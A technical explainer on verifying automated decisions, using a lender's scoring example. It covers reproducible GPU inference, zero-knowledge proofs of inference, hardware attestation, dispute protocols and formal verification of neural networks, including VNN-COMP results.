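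Different chips also do the basic arithmetic differently. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026) notes that NVIDIA, in its documentation for a widely used library, does not promise bitwise reproducibility across chip designs. Cooper and colleagues found that, in BF16, between 31% and 100% of test problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPU types, depending on the model and the test. They first had to remove the effect of the current date, which one model's software inserted into every prompt, because it made tests that ran past midnight look like disagreements between GPUs.

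If a model is too big for one GPU, several GPUs compute partial sums and then combine them. Using four GPUs instead of two changes how the sums are grouped, and Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in hardware, software version and number of devices from their guarantee.

### What "deterministic" serving software delivers

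Within two weeks of the Thinking Machines analysis, LMSYS announced a deterministic mode for SGLang, a popular program for running language models, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). SGLang's documentation page *Deterministic Inference* describes the mode as "fully deterministic". A competing program, vLLM, has a batch-invariant mode.

In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both vLLM's and SGLang's modes. They compared every bit of the scores a model assigns to possible next tokens, while varying the batch and how the server split up or reused a prompt. With a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode also passed every comparison with one attention routine, but with another, the scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between text the model had generated and the same text supplied as a prompt. With a small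 Gemma model, all four configurations of the two programs failed some comparisons in every category. When the researchers changed how vLLM divided a long prompt, none of 90 comparisons matched.

A failed comparison doesn't necessarily mean the answer changed, and Qin and colleagues say it isn't necessarily a bug. But because comparisons can fail, a lender should test its own model before relying on the label "deterministic". Qin and colleagues' own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons. Machine-checked proofs show that scheduling and stored prompts don't affect its scores, assuming the compiler is correct. Vosti generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode but was slower than either program's default mode.

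Deterministic inference can be much slower. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding one request that needed determinism to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, because every request then had to use the slower routines. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system keeps the fast routines and fixes only the values that would otherwise make the choice of routine depend on the batch. After tuning for each level of load, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as the standard settings.

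Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast routines unchanged and make every batch the same size by padding it with dummy requests. In one test, a step that normally took 19.4 milliseconds took 32.6 with padding and 88.4 with batch-invariant routines.

A cheaper option for the lender is to run each application by itself, so that the batch size is always one. This is practical at 10,000 applications a month.

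### Four remedies compared

| Remedy | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed routines on pinned hardware | Identical bits on that setup | Slower runs, and old chips and software to maintain |
| Integer arithmetic | Identical bits on different chips | A rounded model that needs its own tests |
| Higher precision | Fewer flips, with no guarantee | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
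| Comparison within a tolerance | Scores that agree up to a limit | A rerun for each check, and doubt about borderline cases |

Pinned hardware is a reasonable choice for a lender with a small network, but it becomes harder to use if B complains after the chip has gone out of production. Cooper and colleagues reduce the dependence on particular hardware by using only basic FP32 operations, whose results a published standard specifies to the last bit, and by adding in an order that depends only on the size of the problem. The parts of the model they rewrote gave identical bits on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. One of the parts they didn't rewrite still changed a single token in one test. Nobody has yet shown that the method works across manufacturers.

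Integers avoid the problem because whole-number addition gives the same total in any order, provided the total fits in the space available. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a system that converts the weights to integers once and then runs the whole network without floating point. It uses lookup tables for the more complicated functions and computes square roots in integers. But the conversion changes the model. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* examines a common 8-bit method that uses sample inputs to choose its rounding scales. Two versions of the same image classifier, built from different samples, disagreed on 3% to 4% of images. The lender would have to approve one integer version and keep using that exact version.

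Higher precision only makes flips rarer. Yuan and colleagues propose storing weights in BF16 and doing the arithmetic in FP32, which uses 34% less memory than FP32 throughout. Cooper and colleagues tested this method across GPU types and still found different text in up to 0.51% of problems. They explain that no level of precision eliminates flips, because the share of tokens at risk from near-ties is proportional to the rounding error. Ten times the precision therefore gives about a tenth as many flips.

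### Setting a tolerance

An auditor can instead accept small differences, up to a limit loose enough to pass honest reruns and tight enough to catch cheating. There are two main ways to set this limit.

A worst-case limit follows from the rules of arithmetic. For a sum of $n$ numbers, the error is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|,$$

where $u$ is the largest relative error of one rounding. With three significant digits, $u$ is 0.005, and E's four numbers give a limit of about 0.15. No honest order of addition would exceed it, but the two orders in the table were off by only 0.06 and 0.02. The unused room is what a cheat can exploit.

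To set a measured limit, the auditor runs the same model on several types of chip, records how far the results differ, and picks a high percentile of those differences. *TAO* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for each step of a network, such as one matrix multiplication, because small deviations at many steps might otherwise add up to a different answer. For language models, its measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times as tight as the worst-case ones. But a new chip may differ by more than any chip in the sample, and an honest operator using it would then fail the check.

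Yao and colleagues also tried to cheat their own system by searching for changes at each step that stayed within the limits but still altered the model's output. With the worst-case limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded on one language model. None succeeded with the measured limits, even when the researchers made those limits three times as wide, though someone may still find a better attack. The system added only 0.3% to the running time, but anyone who wants to challenge a result must rerun the model on comparable hardware.

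Even a tight limit leaves a dishonest lender some freedom near the cut-off. Suppose the auditor accepts any score within 0.05 of its own, and 10,000 applications a month are spread evenly over scores from 0 to 20. About 50 applications a month will then fall within 0.05 of the approval cut-off. The lender could report a score on either side of the cut-off for each of these, refer the ones from a neighbourhood it wanted to avoid, and still pass every check on the scores.

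The auditor could look for differences that always go against the same group, but hardware can also produce one-sided differences without any tampering. Zhang and Chu found that one setting on an Apple chip flipped 31 decisions of a small network, all in the same direction. It would be safer for the lender and the auditor to agree beforehand on a reference calculation, such as 64-bit arithmetic on a named machine, and use it to decide every case within the tolerance of a cut-off. For 50 applications a month, this would take almost no extra computing.

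## Checking a decision without access to the model

An auditor who wants to rerun B's application needs the lender's weights and B's data. The lender may want to keep the weights secret, and privacy law may keep B's payment history from outsiders. B knows the data but can't rerun the application without the weights.

Cryptography offers a way round this. The lender can prove that a rule it fixed in advance, and still keeps secret, produced the referral.

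### A proof for B's referral

Suppose the lender's three weights are now a trade secret, while the cut-offs are public. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Before applications open, the lender publishes a commitment to the weights, $C = H(\text{weights}, k)$, where $k$ is a long random number that stops outsiders from finding the weights by trial and error. The lender cannot later pass off different weights as the ones in $C$.
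2. When B applies, the lender commits to B's inputs in the same way and gives B the random number that opens this second commitment. B confirms that it contains income band 3, one missed payment and two years employed.
3. The lender computes the score of 9 and refers the application.
4. The lender attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed weights, applied to the committed inputs, lead to a referral. It reveals nothing else about either.
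5. Anyone with the two commitments, the outcome and the proof can run a small program that accepts or rejects the proof.

If A's approval also comes with a valid proof against $C$, the lender used the same weights for both applicants, which is the central requirement of procedural regularity. But if the lender gave A and B different commitments, both proofs could pass even though the lender used different weights. The lender therefore has to publish $C$ where everyone sees the same value.

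To build the proof, the lender writes the decision as equations. With $i$, $m$ and $e$ for B's three inputs and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the weights, they are

$$p_1 = w_1 i, \quad p_2 = w_2 m, \quad p_3 = w_3 e, \quad s = p_1 - p_2 + p_3.$$

B's values are 9, 4, 4 and 9. A referral also requires a score from 7 to 9, so $s - 7$ must be 0, 1 or 2. Proof systems do arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number. If the prime is 97, applicant C's score of 5 gives $5 - 7 = -2$, which becomes 95. Because 95 isn't an allowed value, the lender cannot prove that C should get a referral. *Certified but Private* (2026) describes the general tool, a lookup argument, which proves that secret values all appear in a public table.

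Suppose the scoring program contains the mistyped weight of 2 on missed payments, while $C$ contains the correct 4. The program computes $p_2 = 2$ and approves B with a score of 11. The equation for $p_2$ requires 4, so its two sides differ by 2. The checker can test all the equations at once by multiplying each difference by a random number and adding the results. If every equation holds, the total is 0. Here the total is 2 times a random number, which is 0 only if that number is 0, a chance of 1 in 97. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) uses a prime 254 bits long, which makes it practically impossible for an error to go undetected this way.

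The lender must commit to all its values before it learns the random numbers, or it could choose errors that cancel out. In most systems the random numbers come from hashing those commitments, so the lender can build the proof without an auditor. The checker works on the commitments, with further random values mixed in, and never sees the weights.

### Turning a network into whole numbers

A neural network produces the same kinds of equation, but millions or billions of them. Most of its operations are multiplications and additions, which are easy to write as equations of this kind. Functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, are harder to express. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) explains that these functions often account for most of the computation in a proof when engineers build them from additions and multiplications. Engineers can instead put the function's inputs and outputs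 in a lookup table and prove that every pair the network used is in the table.

The weights also cause difficulty because they are fractions, and the proof system works only with whole numbers. Engineers convert them to fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. If the scale is hundredths, a weight of 0.8137 becomes 81 and an input of 2.374 becomes 237. Their product is 19,197 ten-thousandths, which rounds to 192 hundredths, or 1.92, whereas the exact product rounds to 1.93.

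A proof can emulate floating-point arithmetic instead, but it then takes far longer to produce. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026) proved the main matrix multiplications for a single token in one of the 48 blocks of a 14-billion-parameter language model. This took 95 seconds with whole numbers. They estimated that it would take about 34 hours in floating point, extrapolating from eight columns of each matrix.

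The proof therefore covers the converted model, which may not be the one that made the decision. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model produced a reply. The researchers tested it on an integer version of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta. They also scored 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference against the integer model. None of the replies matched the integer model's first choice at every position, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. One-word labels diverge less often, but the lender would still do best to decide every case with the converted model.

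A coarse conversion can ruin a network's accuracy. In one 7-billion-parameter model, Yoon and colleagues found a normalisation step whose inputs ranged from 0 to about 65,461. The entries in a 65,536-entry table were almost 1 apart, so 66% of the inputs rounded to zero. With tables of that size throughout, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. Giving the normalisation steps a table with 16 million entries repaired the damage. Conversion can also leave accuracy nearly unchanged. Chen, Tang and Kang report that ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had 76.5% accuracy before conversion and 76.0% after.

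### Proving times, proof sizes and overhead

The computing resources needed to produce a proof have fallen quickly, though the published figures come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work. Chen, Tang and Kang used a 64-thread server with 4 terabytes of memory. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues timed an older system, zkLLM, in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the FlashProve figures, which are for one H100 graphics chip and 24 processor cores.

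| System and model | Parameters | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKTorch, ResNet-50 | 26 million | 104 minutes per image | 85 KB | 63 s |
| ZKTorch, Llama 2 | 7 billion | 44 minutes per token | 23 MB | 100 s |
| zkLLM, Llama 2 | 7 billion | 388 s per inference | 183 KB | 2.4 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 400 billion, 17 billion active per token | About 9 s per 1,024-token request | 19 MB | 17 s |

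*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for 174 tokens a minute with the small language model GPT-2 and 86 with Gemma 3, and checking takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. *DiFR* (November 2025) called such proofs impractical, citing an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens would take 18 seconds. Part of the difference is that the older estimate multiplied the proving time for one token by 2,000, while FlashProve covers a whole request with one proof.

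Proving still takes much more GPU time than running the model. Help Net Security reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Committing to the weights takes another 39 minutes, but one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

The lender can afford this. If each application fits into 1,024 tokens, proving 10,000 of them a month would occupy one H100 for about 26 hours, and the proofs would fill 188 gigabytes. An auditor with a 24-thread computer would need 47 hours to check them all, so it might check a sample and leave applicants to check their own. A small network would take far less time to prove. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2026), as cited in noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, gives 0.008 seconds to run one and 0.6 seconds to prove the run. That is a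 75-fold increase, although the paper puts it at 1,000-fold. At 0.6 seconds each, the lender's monthly proofs would take 100 minutes.

FlashProve is a research prototype, and its developers don't promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match.

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to cover the floating-point model that customers actually use. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct to within rounding error. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ samples catch at least one bad piece with probability

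$$1 - (1 - \sigma)^k.$$

If half the computation were bad, 20 samples would miss it about once in a million attempts. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups because a cheating provider could keep generating proofs until one passed.

The check can miss small changes. At the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and still pass. Suppose the lender's model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and then "approve". Changing that last word to "refer" alters only about 0.1% of the tokens but changes the decision. Song explicitly excludes such tampering from the guarantee. Lowering both thresholds from 50% to 10% helps detect smaller changes, but it raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and a 0.1% change is still far below the threshold.

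### Hardware attestation

A lender that finds proofs too expensive can instead use hardware to provide evidence of which software was loaded. Some processors and GPUs can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory the computer's owner cannot read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how such hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. The signature can be traced to a key that the manufacturer controls.

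For B's referral, the auditor would first approve a scoring program and record its digest. The lender starts that program in the protected area, and the chip signs a report containing the program's digest. The program hashes the weights it loads and signs each decision together with that hash. B or the auditor checks the signatures and compares the program's digest and the weights' hash with the approved values. The launch report alone wouldn't be enough, since an approved program can load unapproved weights.

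The model runs in its normal floating-point form, and nobody has to prove each multiplication. *Attestable Audits* (2025) used this technology to run safety tests on language models. The overhead was high because the prototype ran on ordinary processors, but its developers expected suitable GPUs to cut this to as little as five times.

In exchange, B has to trust the chip maker's design and its keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists attacks that extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, and notes that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware. NVIDIA's white paper on its H100 chip puts sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, as noze points out. That exclusion matters because the lender, which B distrusts, may have the machine in its own building. Renting the machine from a cloud company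 would make tampering harder for the lender, but B would then have to trust the cloud company too.

*Attestable Audits* suggests running the same check on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. This makes it harder to present a false result as genuine, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the chips would expose the weights and the data.

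### Rerunning only the disputed step

Dispute protocols take little computation when everybody is honest. The lender and a second firm both run B's application and record a digest after every step. A referee is needed only if their outcomes differ. It finds the first step where the runs diverge and reruns only that step.

Suppose the network has 64 steps. The digests match after step 32, differ after 48, match after 40, and differ after 44, 42 and 41. The two firms therefore agree up to step 40 and disagree about step 41. The referee runs step 41 on the agreed input to see which firm was wrong. Six comparisons were enough for 64 steps, and a billion steps would need about 30.

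*Verde* (2025) adapts this idea to neural networks. It first narrows a dispute to one step of training or inference, then to one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. Two honest firms with different chips could get different results through rounding alone, so *Verde* includes a library of operations that give identical bits on different hardware. The total computation is at least twice but less than ten times that of a single run, with the minimum set by two parties doing the work.

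However, this method gives up most of the secrecy that made it necessary, because the second firm needs the whole model and B's data, and the referee needs the numbers for the disputed step. A lender might accept this under a confidentiality agreement with an audit firm. The method also fails if the two firms collude, because no dispute would reach the referee.

Anchuri and colleagues avoid the second run by sampling. The lender commits to every intermediate value, and the checker picks random paths through the network and recomputes them. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds and 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB, and it exposes the weights along the chosen paths. Random paths can also miss a change that affects only a few values.

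### False inputs and bad rules

A valid proof, like a successful replay, doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the lender falsely recorded a missed payment and committed to that record, B could open the commitment, see the error and object. But if A overstated their income, A would have no reason to object, and the auditor would see only a valid proof. Attestation and a second run wouldn't reveal the overstatement either, because both would rely on the same false number.

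The lender can narrow this gap by having the credit bureau sign its answers and including a check of the signature in the proof. An outsider then knows that the figure came from the bureau, though the bureau may still be wrong. Song likewise does not cover whether what outside tools return is true.

A proof can be valid even if the rule is bad, and secrecy makes a bad rule harder for outsiders to notice. Kroll and colleagues intended the cryptographic evidence to support political, legal and social oversight, which is still needed to judge the rule.

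The lender might prefer to prove a property of the network while keeping the network secret, for example that an extra missed payment never improves an applicant's outcome. *Certified but Private* applies zero-knowledge proofs to guarantees about neural networks. The cryptography hides the network, but someone first has to show that the guarantee holds for every possible applicant it covers.

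## Proving a property for every input in a region

The three inputs have only 4,000 possible combinations of values, so the lender can check every possible applicant. A program can run a small neural network on all 4,000 in seconds. Among these combinations, 3,600 pairs differ only by one missed payment. If the extra missed payment never raises the score in any pair, the lender has proved the missed-payments rule for that network on that machine.

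Checking every combination of input values becomes impractical as the number of input variables grows. Twenty variables with ten possible values each give $10^{20}$ combinations, which would take about three million years to check at a million per second. A runtime monitor checks only the people who apply. To cover all other possible applicants, a solver has to calculate with whole regions of inputs at once.

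### Robustness and monotonicity as theorems

A region is usually a box, which sets a smallest and a largest value for each input. Suppose a network computes one number for each possible outcome, $f_1$ to $f_k$, and picks the outcome with the largest. Let $c$ be the outcome it picks for an input $x_0$. The network is locally robust at $x_0$ with radius $\epsilon$ if

$$\|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon \implies f_c(x) > f_j(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and all } j \ne c.$$

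The left side limits the change in each input to at most $\epsilon$. A solver tries to prove that the margin, $f_c - f_j$, stays positive throughout the box.

The lender might want this property for the network that reads payslips, because a slightly darker scan shouldn't move applicant B into another income band. It wouldn't want the property for years employed, because one more year is meant to get B the loan.

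Monotonicity compares two inputs. Write $s$ for the score, $x_m$ for the number of missed payments and $R$ for the region. The missed-payments rule says that for all $x$ and $x'$ in $R$,

$$x'_m \ge x_m \ \text{ and } \ x'_k = x_k \text{ for every } k \ne m \implies s(x') \le s(x).$$

Rerunning B's file tests a single pair, but the theorem covers every pair in $R$. A solver can check the theorem by analyzing one larger network, made of two copies of the original that share every input except missed payments.

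Networks can lack such properties even when the properties seem sensible. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 50 monotonicity claims about ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Four solvers each found counterexamples to all 50. The organisers had not yet received a description of this benchmark, so it is unclear whether its designers chose claims they expected to fail.

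### Pushing intervals through a network

The simplest way to calculate with a region is interval bound propagation. The solver works forward from the inputs, replacing each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it.

Take a network with two inputs, $x_1$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden units,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

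where relu, the most common choice in such networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose the margin is $2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$.

| Quantity | Smallest value | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.7 |
| $2h_1 + h_2 - 0.5$ | 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 1.4 + 0.7 − 0.5 = 1.6 |

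The inputs to both hidden units are always positive, so relu leaves them unchanged, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ both lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is at least 0.4, which proves that the network picks the same outcome for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. The computed interval is wider than the margin's true range of 0.6 to 1.4, but the proof still holds because the lower bound is positive.

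Now suppose the margin is $h_1 - h_2 + 0.3$. The intervals give it a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.1 and an upper bound of 0.7 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.7. Zero lies between them, so the solver can't determine from these bounds whether the outcome ever changes.

The −0.1 comes from combining $h_1 = 0.3$ with $h_2 = 0.7$, which cannot occur together because the first requires $x_1 = 0.9$ and the second requires $x_1 = 1.1$. Interval arithmetic keeps only the end points of each hidden unit's range and discards the fact that both units depend on the same $x_1$.

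### Keeping track of shared inputs

A solver can instead carry a formula in the inputs. Both hidden units are always on in this box, meaning that relu passes their values through unchanged, so

$$h_1 - h_2 + 0.3 = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 - 2x_2.$$

The two copies of $x_1$ cancel. Since $x_2$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the exact range of the margin is 0.1 to 0.5. The margin is always positive, so the outcome never changes.

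Monotonicity proofs depend on the same cancellation. Under the lender's original formula, with income bands 3 to 4 and two to three years employed, applicants with one missed payment score from 9 to 14, and those with two score from 5 to 10. Subtracting these intervals gives a change of −9 to +1 for the extra missed payment, which doesn't rule out a higher score. If the solver keeps the formula instead, the income and employment terms cancel and the change is always −4.

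Hidden units that can be either on or off within the region are harder. Let $x_1$ range from 0.3 to 1.1 instead. Both units now receive values from −0.3 to 0.7, and relu bends at zero, so no single linear formula describes either unit. The solver encloses each one between two straight lines. With $z_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$,

$$h_1 \ge \alpha z_1 \ \text{ for any } \alpha \text{ from 0 to 1}, \qquad h_2 \le 0.7z_2 + 0.21.$$

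The solver is free to choose $\alpha$. The best choice here is 0.7, which makes $x_1$ cancel again and gives

$$h_1 - h_2 + 0.3 \ge 0.79 - 1.4x_2 \ge -0.05.$$

Plain intervals would have given −0.4. The CROWN family of methods passes such linear bounds through a network, and its refinement α-CROWN searches for the best slopes. In this example, even with the best slope, the bounds neither prove nor disprove the property.

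### Splitting the region

Branch-and-bound settles such cases by dividing them:

1. Compute a lower bound for the margin over the region. If it is positive, the region needs no more work.
2. Otherwise, look for an actual input with a negative margin. If there is one, the property is false.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two and repeat these steps for each part. The solver can cut the range of one input in half, or consider separately the inputs that turn a particular hidden unit on and those that turn it off.

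In the example, one split on the second unit is enough. Where that unit is on, $h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ exactly. Since $h_1$ is never less than $x_1 - x_2$, the margin is at least $1.3 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. Where the second unit is off, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is at least 0.3. Splitting on the first unit would have left one of the two parts undecided, which is why solvers use so much computation to choose where to split.

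For ReLU networks this method eventually gives a definite answer, because once the solver fixes every unit as on or off, the network is linear. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ on/off patterns. An ACAS Xu network has only 300 units, which allows about $10^{90}$ patterns.

No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Once someone has found the right on/off pattern, confirming the violation is a linear problem that computers solve efficiently. Finding the pattern is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c".

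A relu network can encode any such list. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 0 for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, the unit $\mathrm{relu}(b - a - c)$ equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs such as 0.5 have no logical meaning, so the network also computes $x - \mathrm{relu}(2x - 1)$ for each variable, which is 0 only when $x$ is exactly 0 or 1. The sum of all these terms is 0 only for an assignment that satisfies every clause. Proving that the sum is positive throughout the box would prove that no such assignment exists, so a fast method for all relu networks would also be a fast method for 3-SAT.

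This result concerns the worst case, and practical cases are often easier. The competition includes 100 networks built in essentially this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four solvers decided all of them correctly within the time limit.

### What solvers decided in 2026

VNN-COMP gives each tool a network, a property and a time limit. The tool must either report that the property holds or supply a counterexample. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a graphics chip. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, or 94%. A deliberately simple entry that used α-CROWN's bounds without branch-and-bound decided 1,551.

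The overall percentage is flattering, since about a third of the cases concern networks with only 4,000 parameters. These are the winner's results on six of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
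| Malware classification | 102,000–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Image classification (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classification (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu properties, the cases took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

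The number of parameters doesn't determine how hard a case is. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller than VGGNet16, yet the winner left 77 of their 200 cases undecided. Transformers contain operations that are harder than relu to enclose between straight lines, and the benchmark's designers had removed the cases that basic linear bounds could prove. The 18 VGGNet16 properties cover changes to anything from one pixel to every pixel.

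The size of the region matters just as much. In one benchmark for indoor robots, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 claims that a classifier gives the same answer under tiny camera movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot on a bumpy floor would leave the proved region at once. The lender should ask how large a region a robustness proof covers before relying on it.

Accuracy was lower for larger boxes in another benchmark, which uses networks that researchers trained to make proofs easier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN proved that the network's answer was correct and stayed correct when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2%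 of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved that the answer stayed correct for 35.5%.

The same tool won in 2025, when the final ranking included seven tools (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The benchmarks change from year to year, so the rankings don't measure progress. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues suggest adding some fixed benchmarks to measure it.

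### Language models

No VNN-COMP benchmark with a published description involves proving a property of a complete language model. The closest is safeNLP, which tests whether a classifier recognises, for example, that a user wants to know if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the solver examines only the small network, with 128 hidden units, that classifies the list.

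The benchmark's designers defined a region by generating variations of a sentence that keep its meaning, converting them all to numbers and drawing the smallest box around them. A proof covers every point in that box, but a new paraphrase may fall outside it. A refutation is also hard to interpret, because the counterexample is a point in the box that may not correspond to any sentence.

The vision transformers use the same kind of architecture as language models, but they have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, while current language models have billions. The vision transformers' designers also replaced one standard operation to make verification easier. Researchers are working on verifying larger models, and Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 preprint that aims to develop methods for large GPT models.

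NNV, one of the competing tools, has a statistical method that scales better to large networks, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability. If the lender used a language model to read applicants' letters, the model could extract a few facts and a small network or a formula could make the decision. A solver could then prove that this last step obeys the missed-payments rule, but not that the model had counted the missed payments correctly.

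### An untrusted search and a small checker

Solvers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. In the main track, the organisers counted 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. In some of these cases, the tool gave no counterexample or gave one that didn't work. A referee can detect these errors by running the network on any counterexample supplied.

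A false claim that a property holds is much harder to detect. In most cases the organisers don't know the right answer, so they notice the error only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, returned "proved" for all 200 vision-transformer cases. The benchmark's designers had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a program that always returned "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and its vision-transformer result deserves little weight until somebody checks the proofs.

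A certificate makes such a check possible. The solver searches by whatever means it likes and then hands over the data that a much simpler program needs to confirm the answer. For the network with two hidden units, the certificate could state that the solver split on the second unit and used slope 1 for the first. The checker would confirm the following:

- The two parts cover the whole region.
- Where the second unit is on, the margin is at least $1.3 - 2x_2$, and therefore at least 0.1.
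- Where it is off, the margin is at least 0.3.

The checker doesn't repeat the search, so it doesn't consider the splits that failed. A bug in the solver can produce a certificate that the checker rejects, but it can't make a correct checker accept a false claim. Certificates for hard cases can still be very long, since they have to account for every part in the solver's final division of the region.

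This matters more now that AI writes solvers too. The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It decided 3,108 cases in the main track with no recorded wrong answers. Still, few people will want to base a safety argument on code that an AI system wrote and perhaps nobody has read closely. A certificate would let them avoid relying on that code. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

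### TorchLean

George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TORCHLEAN*, describe a system that brings networks, bounds and certificate checks together in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant, software for writing definitions and proofs, and a small core program called the kernel checks every proof. TorchLean represents a network as a graph $G$ of basic operations and defines mathematically what the graph computes, written $[\![G]\!]$. For a property $\Phi$ and a certificate $C$, the aim is a theorem of the form

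$$\mathrm{checkCert}(G, \Phi, C) = \mathrm{true} \implies \Phi([\![G]\!]).$$

The same graph is used to run and verify the network. In the usual workflow, engineers instead export the network to another format before verifying it, and a mistake in the export can leave them with a valid proof about the wrong network.

The simplest test used a classifier for handwritten digits, with images of 8 by 8 pixels and no hidden units. It was right on 349 of 360 test images. The Lean checker certified 318 of them as robust to changes of up to 0.02 in each pixel, and took 0.032 milliseconds per image on average. This is an easy case. For a classifier without hidden units, the worst possible change has a simple formula:

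$$f_c(x) - f_j(x) \ge f_c(x_0) - f_j(x_0) - \epsilon \sum_k |w_{ck} - w_{jk}|,$$

where $w_{ck}$ is the weight that outcome $c$ gives to pixel $k$. The solver has nothing to split.

Networks with hidden layers were harder to verify. On 30 cases in the style of VNN-COMP, also with handwritten digits, intervals computed in Lean proved none, while linear bounds computed in Lean proved 6, taking 14 to 23 seconds in total. An external α-CROWN solver reported proving 13 in about 8 seconds. The other seven were unconfirmed in Lean, but not refuted. George and colleagues trust an external result only after Lean's checker has replayed it.

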